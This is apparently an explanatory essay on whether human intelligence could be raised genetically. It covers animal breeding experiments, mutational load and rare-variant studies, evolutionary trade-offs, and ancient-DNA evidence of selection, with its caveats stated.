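The most famous experiment in breeding rats for maze performance began in the 1920s, when the psychologist Robert Tryon ran 142 rats through a maze with 17 choice points and counted how often each entered a blind alley. He bred the best performers with each other and the worst with each other. By the seventh generation the two lines' scores hardly overlapped, and further selection separated them little more.

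It is less clear what Tryon had selected for. In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave rats from both lines a range of other tests and found that the "maze-bright" rats were not better at everything. They were keener on food, while the "maze-dull" ones seemed afraid of the apparatus. In 1958 Cooper and Zubek raised rats from a different pair of bright and dull lines in three kinds of cage, and the gap that breeding had created almost disappeared in two of them. In ordinary cages the dull rats made about 164 errors and the bright ones 117. In bare cages both lines made about 170, and in cages with toys and ramps the dull rats made 120 and the bright ones 111.

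In 2013, Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After only two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9% between the lines. Large-brained females did better at a task that required telling two symbols from four. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood. Brain and gut both use a lot of energy, so this looks like a real trade-off, although the experiment can't show whether it would grow or fade over a hundred generations.

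Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability. They gave the flies two foods to lay eggs on, one with orange and one with pineapple, and made one of them bitter. Later they offered both foods without the bitter taste and bred only from eggs laid on the food that had not been bitter. They alternated which food was bitter so that flies couldn't succeed by inheriting a fixed preference. Within about 15 generations the flies learned markedly better, but their larvae competed less well when food was scarce. In a later study, Kawecki and other colleagues found that flies from populations selected for learning lived about 15% shorter lives, and that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young.

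These experiments show that natural selection had not pushed learning or brain size in these species as high as it could go. They produced smaller changes than selective breeding did in maize and chickens, partly because they were much shorter. None of them selected for a broad range of mental abilities, and the rat results suggest that a line bred for high scores on a single test may owe much of its success to appetite or boldness.

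### Would intelligence respond like oil or like racing speed?

Human intelligence is influenced by a very large number of gene variants with small effects, which is also what allowed selection to keep changing maize and mice for many generations. Its heritability is also several times that of racing speed. If 28 mice carried enough variation to move a trait by five SD, the human population almost certainly carries enough to produce people more intelligent than any so far. The breeding experiments make this modest version of Hsu's conclusion hard to reject.

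They provide much weaker support for his figure of 30 SD or more. There is no obvious reason why natural selection would have made maize kernels as oily as possible, so it is unsurprising that most alleles that increase oil content were rare. If natural selection favoured intelligence in human ancestors over a long period, the alleles that increase it may already be common, which would leave far less room for further increases. Traits closely tied to survival and reproduction tend to respond faster to selection for lower values than for higher ones, as one would expect if natural selection had already pushed them up. So even if there is plenty of genetic variation in intelligence, most of it could come from alleles that lower it.

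Intelligence also depends on many parts working together. A kernel can gain oil by giving up starch, but a person who gained memory at the expense of attention might not reason any better. Hill describes analyses in which several traits each varied genetically but some combinations of them hardly varied, and selection can't change a combination that doesn't vary. Small samples can also produce this result by chance. Running and flying require coordination between muscles, nerves and metabolism, yet selection still greatly improved the Dummerstorf mice and Weber's flies. But those animals started from ordinary or poor performance, while thoroughbreds come from centuries of selection for speed. Their slow progress may be a better guide to a trait that was already under strong selection.

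The drawbacks would depend on where people live. A smaller gut handicaps a guppy in a stream but might matter little to an animal with a reliable food supply, and broiler chickens survive with bodies that would be hopeless in the wild. Modern people could similarly tolerate some drawbacks that their ancestors could not. But breeders discovered weak legs and low fertility only after causing them, and they could cull the animals that suffered most.

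Even if we could reliably forecast how many SD selection would add to intelligence, we would not know what the resulting people could do. Oil content and bone length can be measured in physical units, so we know that a rise of 43 SD made maize almost five times as oily and a rise of five SD made shin bones 13% longer. Intelligence has no such unit, so a population five SD above today's average might think slightly better than we do or enormously better.

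## Are ordinary people held back by harmful mutations?

Many alleles that raise intelligence may already be common because of natural selection. If so, the remaining genetic differences in intelligence could come mostly from harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. Ordinary people would then be slightly impaired by these mutations, and correcting them might produce someone smarter than anyone so far.

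### How harmful mutations persist

Each person inherits around 70 new mutations, according to the review *The evolution of personality disorders*. Most have no effect, but those that do are far more likely to harm than to help. Selection removes harmful mutations because their carriers have fewer children on average, but this can take many generations, and new mutations keep appearing. The number of harmful mutations levels off when selection removes them as fast as they arise, which geneticists call mutation–selection balance.

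For a gene in which even one broken copy does some harm, the balance is approximately

q ≈ μ / (hs)

Here q is the share of all copies of the gene that are broken, and μ is the chance per generation that a mutation breaks a working copy. People with two broken copies have fewer children by a fraction s, and people with one broken copy suffer a fraction h of that loss.

Suppose μ is 1 in 100,000, and a person with two broken copies of the gene has 10% fewer children on average, while a person with one has 1% fewer. A million people have two million copies of the gene, so mutations break about 20 copies each generation. If 2,000 copies are broken, selection removes 1% of them, which is also 20. The number therefore stays at 2,000, or 0.1% of all copies, which matches the formula (0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001).

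A mutation that reduces its carriers' number of children by 1% lasts about 100 generations on average, and one that reduces it by 0.1% lasts about 1,000. Mild mutations therefore accumulate, while severe ones disappear quickly. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* reports that most of the rare DNA deletions and duplications that raise the risk of psychiatric illness last only two generations, which implies that carriers have roughly half as many children as other people. Even carriers who are not ill tend to have fewer children, as *Reproductive fitness and genetic risk of psychiatric disorders in the general population* found among 150,656 Icelanders without a diagnosis of the disorders it studied.

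The mutational load is the loss of function or fitness caused by all the harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. The average number of these mutations per person equals the number that newly arise in each person times the average number of generations they last. If two of a person's 70 new mutations slightly harmed the brain and such mutations lasted 200 generations, the average person would carry 400 of them. Nobody knows the real figures, because mutations this mild are very hard to detect one by one.

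### The idea of a mutation-free genome

In 2006 Matthew Keller and Geoffrey Miller used mutation–selection balance to explain why some mental disorders persist. *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* notes that disorders such as schizophrenia are highly heritable and reduce the number of children people have, yet remain surprisingly common. Keller and Miller argued that so many genes affect the brain that everyone inherits some harmful mutations, even though selection acts against each one. In 2007 Lars Penke and colleagues applied the same reasoning to intelligence, which depends on so much of the brain that a fault almost anywhere could lower it.

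Hsu's toy model relies on the same idea. If the average person carries n such mutations, each inherited independently, the number per person has an SD of about √n. With an average of 400, the SD would be about 20, so a person with none would be about 20 genetic SD above the average.

If harmful mutations hold ordinary people back, people who carry more of them should score lower on intelligence tests, children of related parents should score lower, and people with extremely high scores should carry fewer harmful mutations than average. Rare variants should also account for a large part of the genetic differences in intelligence, because selection keeps harmful mutations rare.

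### Broken genes and test scores

The most direct test is to count damaging mutations in people's genes and compare the counts with their education or test scores. Ganna and colleagues did this in 2016 with 14,133 people from Sweden, Finland and Estonia. They looked at very rare mutations in genes that hardly vary between people, a sign that selection removes damaged versions. Each damaging mutation was associated with about three months less education, according to the commentary *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?*. The difference more than doubled for mutations in genes that are especially active in the brain. About a third of the participants had schizophrenia, but the association remained when the researchers analysed them separately.

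The UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers, allowed a much larger test. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that people with more rare damaging variants had less education, slower reactions and lower scores on a short reasoning test. Eight genes had large effects. About 1 participant in 1,900 had a variant in one of these genes, *KDM5B*, that cuts the protein short. These carriers had about 1.5 years less schooling and scored 0.55 SD lower in reasoning (about 8 IQ points).

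*KDM5B* is also an example of partial dominance. People with two broken copies have an intellectual disability, while those with one usually fall within the normal range. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in mice. Mice with one working copy did worse than normal mice at remembering a location and recognising a new object, and the gene's activity in their brains was about midway between its activity in normal mice and in mice with no working copy.

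*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) measured general intelligence more directly by combining four tests taken by about 75,000 Biobank participants. It excluded people with schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability. In genes that tolerate damage poorly, each variant that cut a protein short lowered the combined score by 0.071 SD, or about 1.1 IQ points. Each variant likely to damage a protein without cutting it short lowered the score by about 0.6 points.

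The effects appeared only for variants found at most five times among nearly 400,000 people. Damaging variants found 6 to 50 times had no significant effect, as we would expect if selection removes the worst mutations before they spread.

These mutations clearly lower intelligence, but they can't have much effect on ordinary people, because most people have none of them. Only 16% of the participants carried a variant of the first kind in these genes, and 21% carried one of the second kind. Multiplying the average number of each kind by its effect gives a loss of only about a third of an IQ point per person. The true loss is probably larger, because Biobank volunteers are healthier and better educated than most British people, and carriers of damaging variants are less likely to complete the tests. But even if it were three times as large, repairing all these mutations would raise the average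 by only about one point.

The effects of several mutations in the same person seem to add up. *Genetic modifiers of rare variants in monogenic developmental disorder loci* (Kingdom, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in people with two to five damaging variants in genes linked to developmental disorders. A favourable set of common variants partly offset the damage. The results support the additive calculation, at least for small numbers of mutations.

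Inherited mutations may matter less than new ones. *Family-based analysis of the contribution of rare and common genetic variants* compared people with schizophrenia who had done well at school with those who had done badly. Those who had done badly had twice as many new damaging mutations in genes that tolerate damage poorly (0.14 per person against 0.07), but people in both groups had inherited about 1.5 such mutations on average. Inherited mutations are likely to be milder on average, because at least one parent was able to have a child despite carrying them. But the study found only 66 new mutations, and everyone in it had schizophrenia, so it can't rule out small effects of inherited mutations in the general population.

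Effects measured in adults may also not apply to children. The University of Bristol's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* describes a study that compared rare and common genetic variants with the IQs of 6,495 children at ages 4, 8 and 16.

### Missing and extra copies

Some mutations delete or duplicate a stretch of DNA, which changes how many copies a person has of the genes in it. In 2021 Huguet and colleagues looked for deletions and duplications of more than 50,000 letters in 24,092 people, some of whom came from studies of autism. Losing a copy of a gene that tolerates loss poorly lowered IQ by 2.6 points on average, and gaining an extra copy lowered it by 0.8 points.

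One study estimated that losing a copy of any of about 10,000 genes, or half of all human genes, lowers intelligence, though less than 2% have large effects. This estimate relies on a statistical model, because most genes are deleted too rarely to study individually. If it is right, mutations in thousands of genes can lower intelligence, as the load hypothesis requires.

Duplications are harmful even though the extra gene copies are intact. Genes seem to work best in roughly their normal amounts, so having more or fewer copies tends to reduce performance. This fits the view that the human brain is close to a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, although a very different design might be better.

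### Children of related parents

Children of first cousins inherit two identical copies of about one-sixteenth of their genome, on average. If a harmful mutation lies in that part, the child has no working copy to compensate for it. Selection is poor at removing mutations that do harm only in two copies, because most carriers have just one and are unaffected. Such recessive mutations settle at a frequency of about √(μ/s). With the numbers from the earlier example, this is 1% of all copies, ten times the frequency of the partly dominant mutation.

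In 2015 Joshi and colleagues measured how much of each person's genome was identical in both copies, in 354,224 people from 102 samples. People with more identical DNA were shorter, had less lung capacity and scored lower on tests of general intelligence. The effect was equivalent to the child of first cousins being 1.2 centimetres shorter and having ten months less education than other people. The researchers found no such effect on blood pressure or cholesterol.

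The lower average intelligence of inbred people means that recessive alleles mostly lower intelligence, which is good evidence that selection has favoured it. If these alleles raised intelligence as often as they lowered it, inbreeding would make people more varied but wouldn't change the average. Families in which relatives marry may also differ from others in wealth or schooling, but that would not easily explain the same pattern in so many populations.

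The mutation load that inbreeding reveals differs from the load that lowers ordinary people's scores. If having identical copies of one-sixteenth of the genome reduces education by ten months, having identical copies of the whole genome would reduce it by more than 13 years, by simple proportion. People evidently carry many harmful recessive mutations. But most people have a working copy alongside each broken one, so repairing the broken copies would do little for them and would mainly help their descendants.

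### Do the smartest people carry fewer mutations?

*A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* (Spain, Pedroso and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,409 Americans of extremely high intelligence with 3,253 people from the general population. The high scorers had taken university entrance exams at about age 12, and their results put them in the top 3 in 10,000. The study puts most of their IQs above 170, but the top 3 in 10,000 begins at about 151 on the usual scale. A later study of almost the same group, *Fine mapping genetic associations between the HLA region and extremely high intelligence*, gives their IQs as above 147.

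Spain and colleagues found no single protein-altering variant that reliably distinguished the two groups. They then took the rare alleles that showed at least a weak association with group membership and counted how many were more common among the high scorers. By chance alone, there should have been 6.4 of these for every one that was more common in the general population. The expected ratio isn't one to one, partly because the groups differ in size. The actual ratio was 3.4 to one, so fewer rare alleles than expected were associated with high intelligence.

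This fits the load hypothesis, since it suggests that rare alleles lower intelligence more often than they raise it. But differences in ancestry between the groups could produce the same result, as Spain and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested only variants that were already known, so they missed most of the very rare ones that had the clearest effects in the UK Biobank. And the ratio doesn't show how many IQ points the high scorers gained by having fewer harmful alleles.

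Common variants also matter among people with very high scores. Zabaneh and colleagues (2018) compared 1,238 people with similarly high scores with 8,172 controls and found that common variants accounted for about a third of the differences in people's tendency to belong to the high group. The genetic correlation between belonging to that group and IQ in the normal range was 0.86, so mostly the same variants affect both.

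Family data suggest the same continuity. *Thinking positively* (Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2015) used test scores from Swedish military conscripts, including 360,000 sibling pairs and 9,000 twin pairs, and concluded that the top 5% owe their scores to the same genetic and environmental causes as everyone else.

A single new mutation often causes severe intellectual disability, and siblings rarely share it, whereas mild disability usually reflects many inherited differences. Siblings of people with a severe disability have an average IQ near 100, while siblings of people with a mild one average about 85. The clearest cases of damage by one mutation therefore do little to explain why an ordinary person differs from a highly intelligent one.

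### How much of the difference comes from rare variants?

Counting broken genes misses most of the genome, because less than 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used the whole genomes of 347,630 UK Biobank participants to estimate how much rare and common variants contribute to 34 traits, two of which relate to cognition. All the variants together accounted for about 33% of the differences in fluid intelligence, measured with a short reasoning test, and about 35% of those in education.

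Variants with a frequency between 0.01% and 1% contributed about 43% of the total genetic effect on education, the largest share among the 34 traits, compared with an average of about 22%. Rare damaging variants inside genes could explain only a small part of that 43%, so most of the rare variants' effect on education must come from milder variants or from DNA outside genes.

Education depends on family wealth, motivation and local schools as well as intelligence. The effects of rare variants are especially easy to confuse with these influences because most rare variants arose recently, so their carriers often live near one another. A variant that is more common near good schools can then seem to make people more educated. Wainschtein and colleagues found that these geographical patterns had inflated the estimates for both education and fluid intelligence, and they corrected for people's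 birthplaces.

Even if rare variants explained a large share of heritability, that wouldn't prove that people carry a large load of harmful mutations, because every new mutation starts out rare, including the few that are beneficial. *Is missing heritability actually missing?*, a blog post on population genetics, argues that rare variants could explain much of the missing heritability only if strong selection acts on many of the genes involved. Wainschtein and colleagues found little sign of this for most traits. Adding variants with frequencies below 0.01% typically changed the estimated heritability by about 6% in either direction. The main exception was the number of children people had, where the estimate rose from about 7% to 13%. Mutation–selection balance predicts such a rise for a trait so close to reproductive success, but the result is tentative because the method also gave impossible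 negative values for many traits.

Common variants contribute more than rare ones to education and to the average trait. In Chen and colleagues' data, a score based on common variants captured 1.3% of the differences in education, while the two kinds of rare damaging variant together captured about 0.2%. Strongly harmful mutations can't explain the contribution of common variants, because selection keeps such mutations rare. Each person has about seventy new mutations among six billion letters of DNA, so any given letter changes about once in 85 million copies. If a change reduces its carriers' number of children by even 0.1%, its frequency settles at about 1 in 85,000, where new mutations replace the copies that selection removes. A variant that 30% of chromosomes carry must have been nearly harmless to reproduction for most of its history, or sometimes useful.

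But slightly harmful mutations can become common by chance. In a population of 10,000, roughly the long-term effective size of the human population, chance largely outweighs selection if a mutation reduces its carriers' number of children by less than about 0.005%. Some common variants that lower intelligence could be mutations of this kind. The load would then include common alleles that selection had hardly acted against.

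### Variation without damage

People can also differ because of balancing selection, in which selection keeps several versions of a gene in circulation. In the textbook example, one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria and two cause severe anaemia, so the allele stays common where malaria is common. An allele can also persist because it helps in some places or periods and harms in others. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* lists both mechanisms among the possible explanations for heritable differences in personality. If some alleles that lower test scores helped people resist infection or survive famine, neither version is defective, and removing one might do more harm than good.

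Changes in the environment can have a similar effect. An allele that makes a child prefer running about to sitting still may have had no disadvantage before schools existed, but today it might lower the child's test scores. Selection would have had little time to act on it. In *Genetics and intelligence differences*, Plomin and Deary (2015) reject the idea that everyone is genetically the same apart from "rogue mutations" that cause disease. The strong influence of common variants supports their view, although people could still carry a substantial load of harmful mutations.

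### What could repair achieve?

To estimate the effect of removing the load, one needs to know how many harmful mutations people carry as well as how much those mutations make people differ. Suppose that they account for 10% of the differences in IQ, a plausible figure if rare variants contribute about a third of the genetic total for fluid intelligence. If each of n mutations lowers IQ by the same amount and the effects add up, removing all of them would raise IQ by √(0.1n) SD:

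| Harmful mutations in an average person | IQ points lost to each | IQ of an average person after repair | Share of people born with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 115 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 147 | 1 in 10⁴³ |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 250 | effectively zero |

So the same differences between people are compatible with a small gain or an enormous one. A person with these mutations repaired would exceed the top-ranked human's IQ of 195 only if the average person carried more than about 400 of them. The gains would be smaller if the mutations had unequal effects, or if some variants were rare because they reduced reproduction but did not lower intelligence. An IQ of 250 also doesn't correspond to any rank among people, and it depends on effects adding up far beyond anything researchers have observed.

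The table also shows that the smartest people would be nearly free of harmful mutations only if the average person carried few. If the average were ten, hundreds of thousands of people alive today would have none, and repairing everyone else's mutations would raise them only to that level. If the average were in the hundreds, even the smartest people would carry most of the usual number and would gain greatly from repair.

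The simplest way to design a mutation-free genome is to choose the most common letter at every position. That would remove rare mutations, since nearly everyone has the intact version at those positions. But where two versions are about equally common, the more common one could easily be worse. The benefit also wouldn't last without further repair, because every child would start with about 70 new mutations.

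Repairing a genome would restore versions of genes that evolution has already produced, just as correcting every misprint in a chemistry textbook from 1900 wouldn't add quantum mechanics. So even if the mutational load is tiny and repair would add only a few IQ points, a differently designed brain could still be far more intelligent.

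## Why did evolution not make people smarter?

If better brains are possible, it is puzzling that evolution did not produce them, especially since some improvements look easy. In 1999 Tang and colleagues genetically altered mice so their brains made more of a receptor involved in forming memories, and the mice remembered better. When the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig discussed the experiment in 2011, they knew of no natural population that had evolved the same change.

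There are four main explanations for why human intelligence stopped where it did:

| Explanation | Why intelligence is no higher | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Physics or logic rules out anything better | No change to a human brain, however large, improves on the best people |
| Local optimum | Every small change makes the brain worse | Small genetic changes lower intelligence, but a very different design might raise it |
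| Trade-off | Smarter people would have left fewer descendants | Variants that raise intelligence exist but have costs, which depend on how people live |
| Too little time | Helpful variants are still spreading | Variants that raise intelligence become more common over the generations |

A hard limit on human intelligence can't explain why the average person isn't smarter, because many people with the same kind of brain are much smarter. At most, it could explain why the smartest people so far weren't even smarter.

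Missing and extra copies of genes both tend to lower IQ, which fits the idea that the average brain is at a local optimum for intelligence. But many common variants raise test scores slightly, so small improvements are possible. Natural selection may not have made these variants universal because they have drawbacks, because they have not had time to spread, or because they affect reproduction too little for selection to act on. The average brain could still be at a local optimum for leaving descendants, as the trade-off explanation predicts.

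### Too much focus

Hills and Hertwig favour trade-offs as the explanation for why evolution did not make people smarter. They dispute the assumption that more memory, focus and self-control are always better, and begin with cases where too much of an ability makes people worse at a single task.

Suppose someone has to name as many animals as possible in a few minutes. She starts with pets, and the answers come quickly at first and then slow down. If she moves on to farm animals too soon, she misses easy answers, but if she stays too long, she wastes time trying to recall rare breeds of dog. Let F(t) be the reward from spending t seconds on one group and T the time it takes to switch to another. Her reward per second is F(t) / (t + T), and it is highest at the time t* when

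F′(t*) = F(t*) / (t* + T)

She should switch when another second on the same group would bring in only as much as she gets per second on average. Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with a switching time of 5 seconds and a reward of 1 − e^(−0.6t) after t seconds on a group. The best time to switch is then after about 3 seconds. Someone who switches after 1 second gets 72% of the best possible rate, and someone who stays for 10 seconds gets 64%. Performance plotted against focus forms an upside-down U.

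A drug that lengthens focus should therefore help people who switch too soon and harm people who already switch at the right time. Hills and Hertwig cite experiments that fit this pattern. In 2005 Randall and colleagues found that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamines before a test in which they had to find a word that links several others. Low performers improved, but high performers got worse. A drug could fail to help able people because the test is too easy to leave them much room to improve, but that wouldn't explain why the high performers got worse.

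The upside-down U shows that there is a best amount of focus, not of intelligence. If the person in the same example recalled animals more quickly, so that rewards came in twice as fast, the best possible rate would rise by about 25%. She would also do best to switch sooner, after less than 2 seconds. Similarly, a camera takes its sharpest picture at one focus setting, but a better lens would take a sharper one.

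### Gains in one ability, losses in another

Hills and Hertwig also describe trade-offs between abilities. High doses of caffeine often make people anxious and clumsy with their hands. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. But Shereshevskii was bad at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression. People with a large working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, often fail to hear their own name at a noisy party, though this may just be a result of good concentration. Savants, who have one spectacular skill, usually do badly at much else.

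Their most controversial example is a 2006 hypothesis that genes for certain inherited diseases became common among Ashkenazi Jews because a single copy raises intelligence. Hills and Hertwig treat it as established. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call the evidence indirect and circumstantial, and note that the hypothesis predicts higher IQs in healthy carriers, which researchers had yet to confirm.

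The general argument for trade-offs doesn't depend on any of these cases. Suppose a brain has 100 units of energy to divide between reasoning and eyesight, and performance at each is the square root of the energy it receives. An equal split gives 7.1 for each, and no other split gives a higher total. If reasoning gets 70 units and eyesight 30, reasoning gains 1.3 but eyesight loses 1.6. Once natural selection has found the best balance, any further gain in one ability brings a loss in the other that outweighs it.

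The same example shows why such a balance needn't be a serious obstacle. A modest shift towards reasoning, to a split of 55 to 45, lowers the total by only about 0.1%. The best split also depends on how much each ability matters. If glasses made natural eyesight half as important, the best split would be 80 to 20, and reasoning would improve by more than a quarter.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if trade-offs between abilities were the main reason people differ. Trade-offs could still exist. People with bigger houses also tend to own more expensive cars, because some people are richer than others, even though nobody can spend the same money twice. Similarly, some people's brains could be better at everything, perhaps because they have fewer harmful mutations, and still have to divide limited resources between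 abilities. But the positive correlations do show that improving one mental ability needn't make the others worse.

Hills and Hertwig accept that a mind could be enhanced in every ability, but they think this is extremely unlikely given evolutionary theory. Their argument is a reasonable warning about drugs that act on one part of a finely balanced brain. It is weaker against a brain with more resources overall, and it doesn't apply to a machine that never had to find food or raise children.

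### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg turned the puzzle into a test for proposed enhancements, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. The challenge is to explain why, if a change would improve human beings, they have not already evolved that way. Anyone who can't explain this should suspect a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good answer.

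**Changed trade-offs.** A balance that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit people today. Noticing every movement at the edge of vision once helped people survive predators, but the same alertness makes it hard to read a long contract. A drug or gene that improved concentration but reduced this alertness might therefore help modern people, even though it would have endangered their ancestors. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), which updates the argument, suggests that people might also benefit from better abstract reasoning even if it left less of the brain for smell or for navigating by landmarks.

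**Different values.** Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is not the same as what people want. Contraception, for example, reduces the number of children, and many people are glad to have it. Greater mathematical ability could be similar if people who had it led better lives but had fewer children. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who gives this explanation should be able to name the effect that reduces reproduction, because an unidentified one might be a serious illness.

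Evolution can't produce some traits, however useful, because cells build with proteins in water. No animal has evolved diamond teeth or silicon chips. Other traits are out of reach because the intermediate steps are harmful. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so natural selection can't easily shrink it away, while a surgeon can remove it all at once. Some useful changes haven't had time to spread to everyone, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult, which became common only in some populations over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years.

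Answering the challenge removes only one reason to doubt an enhancement, which could still fail for other reasons. Bostrom and Sandberg regard this test as a supplement to clinical trials. We also can't use it to estimate how much smarter people could become, because it applies to one proposed change at a time.

### Was there enough time?

Natural selection can be very slow. In an example from Bostrom and Sandberg, 1 in 10,000 copies of a gene carries a helpful mutation. If the mutation increases reproduction by 0.1%, it takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread to half of all copies. At 10%, it takes only 92 generations, or 2,300 years. Writing is about 5,500 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so the brain has had little time to adapt to it.

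Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the size of the brain. Human brains are at least three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated some six million years ago. If the common ancestor had a brain the size of a chimpanzee's and brain size had an SD of 10%, as it does now, human brains have grown by about 11 SD in 240,000 generations, or one SD every 22,000. The mice that researchers bred for long shin bones gained one SD about every four generations.

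Selection can therefore change a trait thousands of times faster than brains grew. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the mice already had the genetic variation they needed, while tripling brain size probably required many new mutations. But if bigger brains had brought a large net advantage throughout those six million years, we would expect them to have grown faster. The drawbacks probably cancelled most of the benefit for most of that time.

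### What a bigger brain would have cost

Birth limits brain size because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which also has to work for walking upright. A Caesarean section avoids the problem. The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a head's width grows more slowly than its volume. A brain one SD (about 10%) larger than average needs a head only about 3% wider. Doubling the brain would require a head 26% wider, which would rule out most natural births.

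**Energy.** The brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, or about 400 calories a day for someone who eats 2,000. A brain half as large again would need another 200, or about two bananas, if its energy use grew in proportion. In a famine those calories could decide who survived, but many people today could easily spare them. Newborns' brains use about 60% of their energy, according to Bostrom and Sandberg, so the same enlargement would raise a baby's total needs by 30%, compared with 10% for the adult. Before birth, the mother has to supply that energy. Other animals seem to face similar tradeoffs, as the guppies bred for larger brains showed.

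A child could be born with a small head and still develop a larger brain if its brain grew for longer during childhood. Bostrom and Sandberg argue that this was far more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than it is now. If 2% of children died each year, five more years of childhood would mean that almost 10% of those who would otherwise have grown up died first. If 0.02% died each year, the figure would be about 0.1%. Even at the lower death rate, parents would have to support the child for longer, and the child would start having children later.

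**Wiring and signal speed.** Better food and medicine can't make nerves much faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, and many thin ones at only about one. A larger brain has longer connections, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker fibres are faster but take up more space, which makes the brain larger still. Doubling the number of neurons would also quadruple the number of connections if every neuron stayed connected to the same share of the others. Large brains avoid this by connecting mostly nearby neurons, so distant regions have to work more independently.

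Electronic signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, which is three million times the speed of the fastest nerves. Light could cross the diameter of the Earth in about 0.04 seconds, while a signal in a thin nerve fibre takes about 0.15 seconds to cross a human brain. The speed of light limits any mind, but signals in the human brain travel far more slowly than that.

| Constraint | Classification | What remains for any mind |
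|---|---|---|
| Birth | Relaxed by modern life | Nothing |
| Energy | Mostly relaxed by modern life | Thinking needs some energy, but a data centre can draw millions of times as much as a brain |
| Length of childhood | Largely relaxed by modern life | Learning takes time, but developers can copy a trained machine |
| Wiring and nerve speed | Binding on any brain made of neurons | Signals can't travel faster than light |

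Modern life has greatly eased three of these constraints. Safe Caesareans and reliable food have been widely available for only a few generations, so human brains still reflect the old constraints. This is a good reason to expect some room for greater intelligence, but it doesn't show how much a larger brain would help. Brain size correlates only modestly with test scores, and a much larger brain might have wiring problems that brains of ordinary size don't.

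### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

If helpful variants are still spreading, DNA from old skeletons should show them becoming more common. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for such trends in DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, and compared it with DNA from 6,438 modern people. For each variant, they tested whether when people lived helped predict how common it was, after accounting for their ancestry. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted.

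The study also combined variants into polygenic scores. Over ten thousand years, the score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 ± 0.12 SD, with nearly all of the rise before about 2,000 years ago. The signal is spread across many variants. For this score and those for income and schooling, it disappeared only after the researchers removed between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome.

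A rise of 0.74 SD in the score implies a much smaller rise in intelligence. If the score captured about 5% of the differences in IQ, like the one Gusev tested in siblings, the rise would correspond to about 2.5 IQ points. The total rise in intelligence could be several times larger if variants that the score misses changed in the same way, or close to zero if the score is misleading about people who lived so long ago.

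There are several reasons to suspect that it is. Geneticists have been wrong about this kind of evidence before. An apparent case of selection on height turned out in 2019 to be nearly all an effect of population structure, as The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* recounts. Just as a variant common near good schools can seem to make people more educated, one common in a well-fed north can seem to make them taller. If northerners later move south, the variant becomes more common there, and it looks as though selection has favoured height.

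Akbari and colleagues also found an enormous signal for height when they did not correct for ancestry, but it vanished when they did. The rise in the score for years of schooling held up when they used variants identified in East Asia, where population structure should be unrelated to that of ancient Europe. It also held up, though only weakly, when they used studies comparing members of the same family. These checks make it likely that selection acted on something related to the score.

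It is much harder to say which trait selection favored. The score for household income rose by 1.12 SD, more than the score for intelligence, but most of the period came before anyone used coins, so selection probably did not act on income itself. Variants linked to higher test scores and more schooling overlap heavily with variants linked to a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The study found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume. *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution* (Dutchen, 2026) notes that researchers don't yet know what made each gene useful in prehistoric times.

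The scores are even less suitable for comparing the intelligence of different populations. *Not so Fst* (Bird, 2025) explains that a polygenic score becomes less accurate the more distantly people are related to those in the original study, especially for education and cognitive performance. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* adds that a score can include variants that have no effect on anyone. A difference in average scores between two populations may therefore reflect where researchers collected their data.

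Taken at face value, the result counts against a hard ceiling, because variants linked to higher scores were still spreading within the last ten thousand years. It only partly supports the idea that evolution had too little time, because in that case the rise should have continued. A shift in the trade-off fits better. Farming changed what people ate, which diseases they caught and how they lived, so the best balance may have shifted, with the population following until about 2,000 years ago. Akbari and colleagues find direct signs that selection on other variants changed over time, in some cases from favouring a variant to opposing it.

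### Selection in modern Iceland

In the twentieth century, selection seems to have gone the other way. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) scored 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 on genetic variants linked to more education. They estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 SD per decade. Women whose scores were one SD higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer.

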